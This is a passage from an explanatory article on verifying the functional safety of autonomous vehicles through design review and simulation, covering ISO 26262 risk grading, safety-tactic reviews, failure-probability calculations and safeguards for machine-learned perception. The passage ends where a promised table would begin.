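# Verifying the functional safety of autonomous systems by design review and simulation testing

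## What functional safety requires and how the two checks divide the work

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with what happens when a machine's electronics or software malfunction. It matters more when the machine drives itself, because there may be nobody on board to notice a failure and take over. The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. ISO had a third edition in working draft in March 2026, so the 2018 edition is still current.

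Before an autonomous vehicle goes on the road, an assessor has two main ways to judge its functional safety. One is to read the design and look for a suitable safeguard for each safety requirement. The other is to run the system in simulation and watch what it does.

The standard defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. This definition excludes only unreasonable risk. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) point out in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road-safety regulator, that a system that follows the standard still carries some risk, at a level the industry accepts.

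ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as when the module that keeps a car in its lane loses power on a motorway and the automatic steering stops without warning. But a pedestrian detector can miss a person in dark clothing at dusk even when every part works exactly as its makers built it, because the detector is not good enough for the situation. This is a performance insufficiency, and it falls under a second standard, ISO 21448, on what ISO (2022) calls the safety of the intended functionality. ISO concedes there that one could see such a weakness as a systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and deals only with departures from it.

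A working detector that misses a pedestrian raises no error flag, so a safeguard that watches for broken parts does not respond. ISO singles out machine learning as an area where insufficiencies matter, but Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty would remain with hand-written rules, because developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document for learned components, presupposes that the system-level safety analysis already exists.

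### From a hazard to a graded safety goal

That analysis starts with a list of what the vehicle is supposed to do. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues, 2021) applies the analysis to a platoon, a train of vehicles in which a person drives the first and the others follow automatically, exchanging data by radio. The paper lists fifteen functions and combines each with seven standard guide words (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than). For example, combining "keep a sufficiently safe distance" with "less" gives the hazard of too small a gap. The analysis identified 57 hazards.

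A hazardous event is a hazard combined with what the vehicle is doing and where, such as too small a gap while two platoons merge on a highway. After dropping impossible combinations, the team had 340 hazardous events. The team wrote a safety goal for each event, which is a top-level requirement that prevents it, and then merged similar goals until 25 remained. One goal, to keep a safe gap whatever the platoon is doing, covered 56 of the events.

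Each goal then receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (most strict). The level depends on judgements of how badly people could be hurt, how often the vehicle is in the situation, and whether anyone could still avert the harm. Becker and colleagues reproduce the scales for these judgements from the 2011 edition.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
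|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. How often the part fails does not affect the grade.

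The standard uses a lookup table to turn the three classes into an ASIL. When all three classes are 1 or above, the table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A sum of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower gives "QM" (quality management), which means that the hazard needs no ASIL and ordinary development discipline is enough.

Becker and colleagues applied this to lane centering, a function that steers a car to keep it in its lane. In one of their cases, the system steers too little and the car drifts off a divided highway at between 100 and 130 km/h while the driver is not paying attention. The car would probably hit something rigid beside the road, possibly killing people, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such driving, so exposure is E4. The inattentive driver is unlikely to catch the drift, so controllability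 is C3. The three ratings add up to ten, which is ASIL D. If drivers could normally correct the drift, controllability would be C2 and the sum would be nine, which is ASIL C. Analysts repeat this for every situation (Becker and colleagues had 48) and keep the worst result for the hazard.

### What changes when nobody is driving

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018) defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. For most of the car's history, that meant the driver. Engineers now sort driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no supervision within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. A Level 5 vehicle needs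 no supervision and has no such limit on where it can operate.

Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on how to rate controllability at Levels 4 and 5. Some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so the team assigned all of them C3, the most cautious value. Unexpected loss of lane centering is rated ASIL B when an attentive driver is supervising, but ASIL D when the driver is inattentive or the car is at Level 3 or above. Reaction times explain the difference. One study they cite found that a distracted driver needs about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert, and others estimate that attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and over 330 metres in ten seconds.

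C3 is still an assumption. ISO's definition of controllability also counts passengers and people near the vehicle, so a pedestrian who can jump clear might in principle improve the rating. In *Controllability and Driving Automation*, Shah and Ibarra (2025) object that assuming the worst gives a stricter grade to a part that contributes nothing to the automation and fails in the same ways as before, merely because of the vehicle around it. A manufacturer can accept the stricter grade or depart from the standard by rating the risk some other way. Shah and Ibarra would like the definition revised, but admit that a careless revision could introduce new risks.

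*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that the problem extends beyond one badly fitting parameter. If a fault limits a human-driven car's braking to 4 m/s², the analyst estimates exposure from how often ordinary driving requires harder braking. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down and leave a bigger gap, so it hardly ever needs to brake harder. Exposure then depends on the design, and treating it as a fixed input makes the analysis circular. The list of situations to analyse is also nearly endless. The paper proposes setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from minor damage to death, and writing safety goals that keep each type of incident below its share of that maximum.

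They make an exception for systems with a very limited operational design domain (ODD), where the possible situations are not endless, and that seems right. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) carried out the ordinary ISO 26262 analysis for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the motorway hard shoulder. An analyst can list the situations that vehicle will meet, but not those a robotaxi will meet in a city.

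### From the goal to a component

The safety goal "Prevent unexpected loss of lane centering" is too broad for whoever builds the camera to work from, so engineers break it down with a safety analysis, commonly a fault tree. The analyst writes the violation of the safety goal at the top and works downwards, noting at each step what could cause the event above. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The branches end in failures of individual components.

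In a much simplified fault tree for a car that leaves its lane under automatic steering, three causes might sit under an OR gate: the car's estimate of its lane position is wrong, it computes a wrong steering command, or the steering motor does not respond. The position estimate is wrong only if the camera delivers bad data AND the cross-check against the map misses the error. A camera fault therefore cannot violate the safety goal by itself, but a dead steering motor can, so the designers need to address that failure.

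An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of independent failures, so two failures that each have a one-in-a-thousand probability occur together with a probability of one in a million. An OR gate roughly adds the probabilities, as long as they are small. The multiplication is not valid when both failures can share a cause. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and goes into a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift the same way, the difference stays below the threshold and the system does not detect the fault.

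Other techniques serve the same purpose. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a system's parts and traces the consequences of each one failing. Becker and colleagues combined it with systems-theoretic process analysis, which covers unsafe commands as well as broken hardware.

All of them should end in functional safety requirements (FSRs), and the analyst assigns each FSR to one component. Kochanthara and colleagues give an example in which one car automatically follows another. If its acceleration sensing fails, the lead car must not send wrong acceleration data to the car behind. The requirement applies to the lead car, although the danger is to the car behind. They advise against spreading an FSR over several components, because responsibility for it becomes unclear and it may be possible to check only by testing the assembled system.

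An FSR inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves, which pushes grades up. In the platoon, only 7 of the 25 safety goals were ASIL D, but 17 of the 31 FSRs were. Seven is the paper's itemised count, although an earlier passage puts most of the goals at D. The number of FSRs depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the system. Kochanthara and colleagues note that industrial projects derive more than 100 FSRs from a similar number of goals, and attribute their own low figure to a simplified architecture of eight components. Becker and colleagues derived 47 FSRs from just five goals.

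### Two descriptions of the same vehicle

Those eight components belong to the functional architecture, which describes a system's functions and how they interact, but not how they are implemented. "Sensor fusion", for example, is one box in the diagram, with an arrow in from the sensors and another out to vehicle control, whichever computer runs it. Fault trees need this view because the analyst can draw it before anyone has written code.

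The technical architecture describes the software and hardware that implement the functions, including which program performs the fusion, which processor it runs on, which data bus it uses, and what happens when a message arrives late. Two vehicles can have the same functional architecture but completely different technical ones. An FSR comes from the functional architecture, but any safeguard that fulfils it has to exist in the technical one, so a reviewer needs both and a reliable way to match their parts.

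The reviewer's findings go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument's claims must hold throughout the ODD. The United Nations' June 2026 regulation on driverless vehicles is based on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

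Engineers also distinguish verification, which establishes whether the system meets its written requirements, from validation, which establishes whether meeting them makes the vehicle safe in its intended use. A detector that must recognise pedestrians at 50 metres in daylight can pass every verification test, but validation may then reveal that people on the intended route mostly cross after dark. ISO 26262 arranges the work as a V, with requirements and design running down the left arm and integration and testing up the right, so that each level of testing checks the system against the specification at the same level.

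### What a review can settle and what a simulation can

Much of the testing on the right arm can take place in simulations that include varying amounts of the real system. In model-in-the-loop simulation, engineers connect a model of the controller to a model of the vehicle and its surroundings before the final code exists. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the actual code replaces the controller model but runs on an ordinary computer. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the real control unit runs that code while a simulator sends it sensor signals in real time and reads its commands.

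An FSR might require a car to notice within half a second that its lane camera has stopped sending fresh images, and then to begin slowing down. A reviewer checks the architecture documents, models and code for a mechanism that could do this. One example is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence reveals that a component has failed. It is one of the general design decisions known as safety tactics. If the design has no such mechanism, the reviewer has found a gap without running the car. If it has a heartbeat, the design could meet the requirement, but the reviewer does not yet know whether the timer is set correctly or whether the braking command gets through when the processor is busy.

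Simulation testing checks whether the implemented system meets the requirement in the cases run. For example, a tester can freeze the camera image and time the car's response. If the car slows after 0.4 seconds on a straight dry road, the system meets the requirement on that road. The tester has learned little about the same failure in a bend or in rain, and even the straight-road result depends on how accurately the simulator models the car.

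The two checks also differ when a camera is working but sees poorly. The camera still sends its heartbeat signal, so a reviewer who looked only for safeguards against dead components would mark the requirement as met. A tester who simulates low sun or worn lane markings may still see the car drift. Reviewers can also look for safeguards against this weakness if someone has written a requirement for it.

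ISO 26262 sets out in detail how to get from item to hazard to safety goal to FSR, but according to Kochanthara and colleagues, it prescribes no method for assessing the functional safety of an existing architecture. The standard does include a clause on verifying the functional safety concept, the document that holds the FSRs, and its vocabulary provides for assessments by people with a set degree of independence. But a team with a finished vehicle and a list of FSRs has to find its own procedure for comparing the two.

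## Reviewing a design for safety tactics

Kochanthara and colleagues proposed a procedure that compares each functional safety requirement with a short catalogue of safety tactics. A tactic describes what a safeguard does but not how to implement it, so an engineer could build a heartbeat check with a timer, a separate chip or a few lines of code.

### The catalogue

Architects already used tactics for other software qualities when Wu and Kelly extended the idea to safety in 2004. Their hierarchy divides tactics into those that avoid failures, those that detect them and those that contain the damage. Huang (2013), in *Safety-Oriented Software Architecture Design Approach*, adds practical rules for choosing among them. Most tactics cover only one aspect of safety, so designers combine several. Some tactics also don't suit certain types of system. For example, rollback, which returns a system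 to an earlier saved state, doesn't help the controller of a moving train, but that controller can still switch to a simpler mode of operation.

Kochanthara and colleagues used a later list of 13 tactics, which leaves out rollback and adds heartbeat and override. These tactics fall under the same three aims.

| Aim | Tactic | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | Simplicity | Cuts the system down to the functions it needs |
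| Avoid failure | Substitution | Uses a more reliable component instead of a less reliable one |
| Detect failure | Sanity check | Rejects data that is malformed or impossible |
| Detect failure | Condition monitoring | Checks a running component against its expected behaviour |
| Detect failure | Comparison | Compares the outputs of channels that do the same job |
| Detect failure | Heartbeat | Has a component send a regular signal and treats silence as failure |
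| Contain failure | Replication redundancy | Adds identical copies of a component |
| Contain failure | Diverse redundancy | Adds a second component with a different design |
| Contain failure | Voting | Uses the output on which most channels agree |
| Contain failure | Override | Lets one unit replace another's output, often to force a safe state |
| Contain failure | Degradation | Drops to a reduced set of functions |
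| Contain failure | Repair | Restores a failed component to full function |
| Contain failure | Barrier | Shields a component from unintended influence by others |

A tactic is too abstract to build from, so engineers also keep catalogues of safety patterns, which are concrete structures that implement one or more tactics. Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner (2013), in *Security Analysis of Safety Patterns*, treat each pattern as a change to a basic system with one input, one processing channel and one output. They apply the heterogeneous duplex pattern to a device that protects an electricity substation from over-voltage. Two processors each receive their own sensor data and run differently written software. Both test themselves regularly and send the results to a separate chip, which switches to the backup processor if the primary fails its test. The pattern combines diverse redundancy, condition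 monitoring and override.

The same group also linked 15 widely used patterns to the tactics they use. A reviewer who finds a tactic missing can look up which of these patterns, if any, would supply it. None of the 15 uses simplicity, substitution, barrier or repair, according to *Safety Tactics Analysis in Architecture Patterns*, a web note that tabulates the links.

### From a requirement to a verdict

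The reviewer starts with the vehicle's technical architecture and a list of FSRs, each assigned to one component of the functional architecture. The reviewer then takes these steps.

1. Group the FSRs by component.
2. Compare every pair of FSRs within a group, looking for conflicts, and resolve any conflict before going on.
3. For each FSR, list the tactics that could meet it, alone or in combination.
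4. Search the models and code of that component, and of any safety mechanisms attached to it, for those tactics.
5. Record the FSR as met if the design contains a workable combination of the listed tactics, and as unmet if it does not.
6. For each unmet FSR, propose safety patterns that use the listed tactics.

Two FSRs conflict when no design could meet both. In an example from Kochanthara and colleagues, one FSR requires a sensor to send a fault message when it fails, and another requires it to stop sending messages. They trace such a conflict to a flaw in the functional architecture, in how the team divided the scenario into functions, or in the scenario itself.

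A list of *n* requirements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 31 FSRs need 465 comparisons and 100 would need 4,950. Comparing only the FSRs that belong to the same component cut the 465 to 60. This is safe only if requirements on different components cannot conflict, which seems too strong an assumption. Suppose a faulty radio must fall silent, and a car's controller may leave the platoon only when it receives a radio message. Each requirement makes sense for its own component, but together they could trap a car in the platoon after its radio fails. Comparing requirements only within each component would miss this conflict.

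The reviewer lists the applicable tactics either by working down the hierarchy or by matching the wording of the FSR to the description of each tactic. For example, the earlier requirement was that a lead car must not send out wrong acceleration data when its sensing fails. The catalogue describes diverse redundancy as adding a redundant system that can detect or mask failures, including failures in the specification. A second, differently designed acceleration sensor would do that, so the reviewer adds diverse redundancy to the list.

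This procedure borrows the use of tactics as stored design knowledge from the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), the most widely used method for reviewing software architectures. ATAM reviewers collect scenarios, rank them, and examine how each design option affects qualities such as performance. They look for decisions that strongly affect one quality, and for decisions that improve one quality but worsen another. For example, a second computer might make a car more dependable but slow its reactions, because the two computers have to agree. Kochanthara and colleagues could not use ATAM unchanged, because it does not include functional safety among its six quality attributes and has no systematic way to break a scenario down into requirements for single components.

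A tactic review may propose several patterns for an unmet requirement, but it does not weigh them against each other. ATAM is designed to do that, so it would still be useful after the review.

### The platooning Twizy

Kochanthara and colleagues tried their method on a car from i-CAVE, a Dutch research project. The car was a Renault Twizy, an electric two-seater, and the project had added sensors, actuators and two computers so that it could drive in a platoon. The hazard analysis produced 31 FSRs, 16 from treating the car as a single vehicle and 15 from treating the whole platoon as one system. A conventional single-vehicle analysis would therefore have missed nearly half of them.

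The reviewers found no conflicts. They then searched the car's software, written in MATLAB and Simulink, for the 13 tactics. The design met six of the 31 FSRs, three from each group.

One of the six concerns the sensors that observe the surroundings. If they fail, the car must not have incorrect distances to nearby vehicles and objects. The reviewers found four tactics for this. Each message carries a cyclic redundancy check, a short code computed from its contents, so the receiver can recompute the code and reject a message altered in transit (sanity check). Each message also expires after a set time (heartbeat). A watchdog in the separate safety-management software monitors the sensors (condition monitoring), and each sensor has its own software interface so that a fault in one does not affect the others (barrier).

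Another requirement was that a failure in the vehicle-control software must not block or alter the driver's input. The designers met it with a single tactic, sending the driver's commands to the actuators by a route that bypasses that software. The reviewers classified this tactic as simplicity.

One of the 25 unmet requirements was that a failure in the software interface to the actuators must not send incorrect signals to the hardware. This interface is the last software a command passes through before the car steers or brakes, so safeguards earlier in the chain cannot catch an error that arises there. The reviewers found no workable combination of tactics to meet the requirement, though a sanity check that rejects impossible steering angles might be part of a remedy.

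The design met only six of the 31 requirements, but the car was an unfinished prototype, and some of the unmet requirements belonged to parts the team had not yet built. The figure therefore reflects how far the project had got and does not indicate how a production car would score. Four of the project's system architects looked at the results and confirmed that the safeguards behind the six met requirements existed and that the others were missing. This is decent evidence that the reviewers read the design correctly, though it is weaker than a blind comparison because the architects saw the verdicts before giving their opinion. It does not show whether the six safeguards are good enough.

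### What a matching tactic leaves open

The catalogue does not assign an ASIL to any tactic, so the method cannot set stricter requirements for a heartbeat at ASIL D than at ASIL A. Kochanthara and colleagues leave this limitation to future research.

The list of tactics is also incomplete, as they acknowledge, so a reviewer may mark a requirement as unmet when the design meets it with a tactic that is not on the list. The same error can occur when a safeguard is in the hardware, because the method examines only software. The architects' agreement suggests that neither problem distorted the Twizy results. A production car would be a harder test because it has far more safeguards in dedicated hardware.

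Deciding whether a tactic fits a requirement takes judgement. To limit bias, Kochanthara and colleagues consulted at least three experts besides the first two authors at each step that needed judgement, and had them work independently. Carnegie Mellon University's *Actionable definition of Safety Design Patterns* (2020) describes tactics and patterns as informal, and finds that selecting and combining them takes strong expertise. It adds that the order in which engineers apply patterns matters. For example, if a team first duplicates a channel and then adds a monitor, both copies may depend on that one monitor.

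The most serious limit is that a tactic can be present without being adequate. One FSR for the Twizy requires that a radio link failure not cause a car to send incorrect information to, or accept it from, a vehicle joining or leaving the platoon. The reviewers recorded this FSR as met because the cars exchange heartbeat messages, but a heartbeat shows only that the link is working. A radio that transmits a wrong speed on schedule would pass. The method produces the same verdict for the sensors that measure the car's own motion, although the safeguards there fit the requirement better. That FSR concerns interference that corrupts data, and the design has a cyclic redundancy check and a message counter.

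Engineers have to test a tactic to find out whether it works. Gurbuz, Tekinerdogan and colleagues, in *Test Suite Assessment of Safety-Critical Systems using Safety Tactics*, use the chosen tactics to judge whether a set of tests is thorough enough. A reviewer's verdict also applies only to the version they read. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy and Comprehensibility in Architectural Tactics Detection*, warn that developers can accidentally remove a tactic in a later edit because nothing in the code marks it as a deliberate safeguard.

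### Failures with a shared cause

The difference between a safety tactic being present and being adequate matters most for redundancy. Suppose a system has two channels, each able to do the whole job and each with a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing in an hour of driving. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Suppose that 2% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both channels, such as a voltage surge or a bug in shared code. These common-cause failures occur with a probability of 0.02 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, while independent failures of both channels add only about 10⁻⁸. The pair is therefore about 200 times more likely to fail than the product of the two channels' failure probabilities suggests.

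Making each channel more reliable helps less than one would expect. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable and the shared fraction stays at 2%, the independent part falls a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹⁰, but the shared part falls only tenfold, to 2 × 10⁻⁷. To keep the shared part of the original pair to 10⁻⁸, at most one failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause. Checking that a design includes redundancy does not establish that fraction.

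Replication redundancy is more vulnerable to design faults than diverse redundancy, because identical copies contain the same faults. Diverse redundancy is meant to address this by using different designs, but the channels can still have shared dependencies. In the substation device of Preschern and colleagues, the two processors run different software but accept firmware updates over the same local network, so the safety of both depends on the device's check of each update. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* prioritizes avoiding faults through careful design and testing over tolerating them.

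### Calculating failure probabilities from the design

One could answer these objections by calculating how often a design would fail. *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (Kölbl and Leue, 2018) does this with a software tool called QuantUM.

The engineer first describes the design in SysML, a standard diagram language for systems. Block diagrams show the software functions and the computer that runs each one. State charts show how each function and computer behaves when it works and when it fails. The engineer then adds failure, detection and repair rates, and writes a logical expression for the dangerous condition, such as "the primary channel is down and the backup channel is down".

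QuantUM explores every state that the modelled system can reach. It looks for the shortest ordered sequences of events that lead to the dangerous condition and arranges them in a fault tree. It calculates the probability of each sequence by treating changes between states as random events that occur at the given rates. Engineers can then change the diagram and rerun the analysis with little effort.

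Kölbl and Leue compared two architectures for an autonomous car. In both, a primary computer perceives the surroundings and plans a path, and a backup computer runs simpler versions of the same functions. A selector switches to the backup path when the primary channel fails. The selector runs on a third, highly reliable computer in one architecture and on the backup computer in the other.

The analysis assumed a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for the primary and backup computers and 10⁻⁸ per hour for the third computer. It also assumed that the hardware detects 99% of its faults, and that a software function copes with 90% of the detected faults that affect it. The safety goal was that the vehicle always receives driving commands. Over a one-hour drive, the probability of violating this goal was 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ with the selector on the third computer and 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ with the selector on the backup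 computer, over 300 times higher.

The larger figure is the sum of two probabilities. The backup computer has a fault with probability 10⁻⁴, and 1% of its faults go undetected and stop the selector, which contributes 10⁻⁶. The model spreads the detected faults evenly over the three functions on that computer, so a detected fault affects the selector with a probability of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The selector fails in a tenth of those cases, which adds 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. Hosting the selector made the backup computer a single point of failure, even though its purpose was to protect against single failures.

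Both versions contain the same redundancy, backup and switch, so a reviewer who matched tactics could easily have given them the same verdict. The calculation measures how much the selector's position matters, which the tactic catalogue cannot do.

It also showed that the version with the selector on the third computer was slightly worse on another safety goal, which required the emergency mode to last at least ten seconds once the car needs it. The figures were 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ for this version and 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ for the other. Few reviewers would have guessed this result. It occurs because the other version more often fails without entering the emergency mode at all, and so has fewer chances to fail during it.

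Calculated figures also need checking. Kölbl and Leue improved the second version by raising fault detection on the backup computer to 99.99% and the selector's success rate in handling errors from 90% to 99%. They report that these changes cut the overall probability from 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. The second change cuts unhandled errors from 10% to 1%, which should reduce the selector's share of that probability tenfold, but the published share falls a hundredfold, from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. The changes clearly lower the overall probability, but perhaps by less than reported.

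The method also rests on strong assumptions. Kölbl and Leue admit that the rates are hard to determine, and defend the calculation mainly as a way to compare designs that use the same assumed rates. This defence is fair unless the model omits something that would change the comparison, such as a common cause of failure. Kölbl and Leue gave the primary perception software a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If 2% of those failures also disabled the backup perception software, perhaps because both misread the same unusual scene, each version's total would rise by 2 × 10⁻⁶. The totals would then be about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the ratio between them would fall from over 300 to about three. QuantUM can analyse a common cause only if an engineer has included it in the diagram.

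In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) score how much each sensor contributes to a capability, from 0 to 1. They combine the scores of overlapping sensors as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so two sensors scoring 0.8 give 0.96. They warn that this is not a probability and that analysts must model common causes of failure separately. Their method then gives each capability the score of its weakest layer, such as sensing, computing or power, and rejects any design that falls below a threshold after any listed fault. A separate check covers directions, because a car may still be able to detect objects in general after losing all sensing on one side. They demonstrate the method on an invented architecture with illustrative thresholds and report no results from a real vehicle.

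Size is another constraint. Kölbl and Leue's model had six software functions on three computers, and analysing each version for the main safety goal took about an hour on a desktop computer. Kochanthara and colleagues mention a reference architecture for autonomous vehicles that has 39 functional components. They judge that existing formal methods, which prove properties of a design mathematically, do not scale. Kölbl and Leue list better scaling as future work, and their analysis excludes the behaviour of neural networks.

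### Learned functions in aircraft

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examined patterns that aircraft designers already use, along with newer proposals, and asked what each would require if one of its parts were a neural network. Unlike matching tactics, this approach requires the reviewer to state the conditions under which a pattern works and then judge whether anyone could meet them.

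Aviation assigns each function a development assurance level, from A (most critical) to E, which determines how rigorous the development process must be. In the simplest pattern, a single channel, the learned function must satisfy every safety requirement by itself. Fenn and colleagues find this unlikely to be acceptable for anything above minimal requirements, because there is no broadly accepted way to establish the failure rate of a learned component. If they are right, there is also no broadly accepted way to establish the perception failure rate that Kölbl and Leue needed as an input.

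A monitor can reduce the level of assurance that a complex function needs. In conventional practice, designers can build the function to level C and add a simple monitor, built to level A, that disconnects the function when its output is invalid. This protects against wrong outputs but leaves the aircraft without the function. A backup solves that problem, but the basic pattern requires the main function to detect its own failure, which learned functions do poorly.

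Designers therefore combine the two patterns in what they call runtime assurance. Trusted monitors watch the learned function and switch to a trusted alternative when they detect danger. Fenn and colleagues accept that the evidence for this pattern in aviation is compelling. But if the monitors, the switch and the alternative are at level A, current practice requires that the learned function reach at least level C, that the monitors detect all its failures under all operating conditions, and that none of its failures cause a monitor to fail. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could achieve the third requirement, but they are unsure whether the other two are feasible.

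Unfamiliar inputs are difficult to detect because many of the monitors for them are themselves machine-learned. Designers may also be tempted to save effort by feeding the monitor the same pre-processed data as the neural network. The pre-processing software then needs the monitor's higher level of assurance. Otherwise, one error in that software could cause both the network and its monitor to fail, which is again a common-cause problem.

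Some newer design patterns look safer on a diagram than they are. One design for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft uses neural networks for most situations and a conventional lookup table for those where the networks perform poorly. Only one of the two channels handles any given situation, so the design does not provide diverse redundancy, although a reviewer might think it does. If either channel fails, the aircraft loses collision avoidance in the situations that channel handles. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is in effect a single channel, and that its main benefit is to save memory and power.

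Another pattern, from road vehicles, enlarges the box that a detector draws around each object. There is a mathematical proof that the enlarged box contains the whole object. The proof covers only objects that the detector has found, so the pattern does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian.

Fenn and colleagues also reject on principle a road-vehicle pattern that substitutes a worst-case value when a perception system is too uncertain about a quantity such as road grip. Some versions tolerate more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Aviation's fail-safe rules require margins against unforeseeable conditions, and these adaptive versions trade some of that margin for performance. Small reductions in margin can add up across air traffic until the whole system runs at a higher risk than anyone approved. The same design could therefore pass a safety review for road vehicles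 and fail one for aircraft.

### Automating the review

All these reviews take a lot of experts' time, and a team should repeat them whenever the design changes. *A Model-based System Engineering Plugin for Safety Architecture Pattern Synthesis* (Dantas, Munaro and colleagues, 2022) automated the choice of patterns, which safety experts otherwise make by hand. Since then, researchers have begun using language models for the slower work of reading code.

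Cao and colleagues combine a language model with smaller models that they trained to detect tactics. The smaller models supply knowledge of the tactics, and the language model writes an explanation that a developer can check. *Green Architectural Tactics in ML-enabled Systems* (2026) is closer to the method used on the Twizy, although its subject is energy use. A language model receives a list of 15 energy-saving tactics and searches source code for these and for tactics that are not on the list. A version for safety tactics could help with the incomplete catalogue, but it would have the same difficulty judging whether a tactic that is present is also adequate.

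Other work checks a design's behaviour instead of looking for named tactics. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) uses language models to turn requirements into event chains, which record which events trigger others, in what order and within what time. A program can then search the chains for missed deadlines, broken links and missing safety reactions. This goes somewhat further than checking that a safeguard is present, because it can also show that the safeguard reacts too late.

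In October 2026, *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* extended the approach to code and diagrams. A language model also converts written safety guidelines into formal rules, and the system checks the event chains against them. When a check fails, the system corrects the design and checks it again. The test cases were three faulty driver-assistance designs: a car that accelerates despite detecting a pedestrian, one that brakes based on sensing that the design doesn't include, and one that brakes before detecting anyone.

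Three cases are too few to estimate how many faults such a system would miss. The rule check is mechanical and repeatable, so the weak point is the translation before it. If one language model writes both the event chains and the rules, it may make the same mistake about a requirement in both, and the check will then pass. An engineer could catch this by comparing the rules with the original guidelines, which would take far less reading than a full code review.

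## Reviewing the safeguards around machine-learned components

A program can check a design only against rules that someone can write, and nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers instead train a neural network on many labelled images to recognise pedestrians. A reviewer can therefore learn very little from the component's code about how it will behave.

### Why safety tactics are not enough

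In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed which requirements in the software part of ISO 26262 still made sense for a learned component. They counted 83 software methods in that part, such as coding guidelines, walkthroughs and measures of test coverage. The standard is based on the assumption that enough rigour in development brings the software's error rate down to an acceptable level, and it does not focus on measuring that rate.

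Salay and Czarnecki identified two obstacles to applying this approach to machine learning. One is the lack of a specification, which would cover every possible input. A training set covers only its own examples, so it cannot replace a specification. Dangerous situations also tend to be rare in the data, and road conditions can drift away from those in the training images.

The other obstacle is that people cannot read a neural network. An engineer reviewing a hand-written pedestrian classifier could notice bad logic even without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian is, but could not do so by reading a long list of numerical weights.

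To measure the effect, Salay and Czarnecki gave each method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if the standard only recommends it. They then calculated the share of the total weight held by methods that remain usable, averaged over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
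| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems. A method is useful only if it works despite both, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, by weight, are usable.

The 83 methods also include ten for detecting and handling errors while the software runs, which are similar to the safety tactics. The system relies on them more when so much verification is missing, but they are poorly suited to a learned detector. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian still sends its heartbeat signal on time, so heartbeat monitoring misses the error. A sanity check can reject a pedestrian ten metres tall, but it cannot reject an empty road, which is a plausible output. Replication does not help either, because copies of a network make the same mistakes and a vote between them will not expose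 the error.

Diverse redundancy is more useful, though two different networks trained on similar images may overlook the same things. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) therefore favour channels that use different kinds of algorithm or sensor. The network's confidence score is no substitute for an error flag, because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*).

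### What a reviewer can look for instead

In 2020, Mohseni and colleagues sorted the remedies for these weaknesses into inherently safe design, safety margins and fail-safe mechanisms. The table groups the main AI-safety practices in the same way and lists evidence that would show a reviewer each is present. The boundaries between the groups are loose. For example, data coverage could arguably count as a safety margin.

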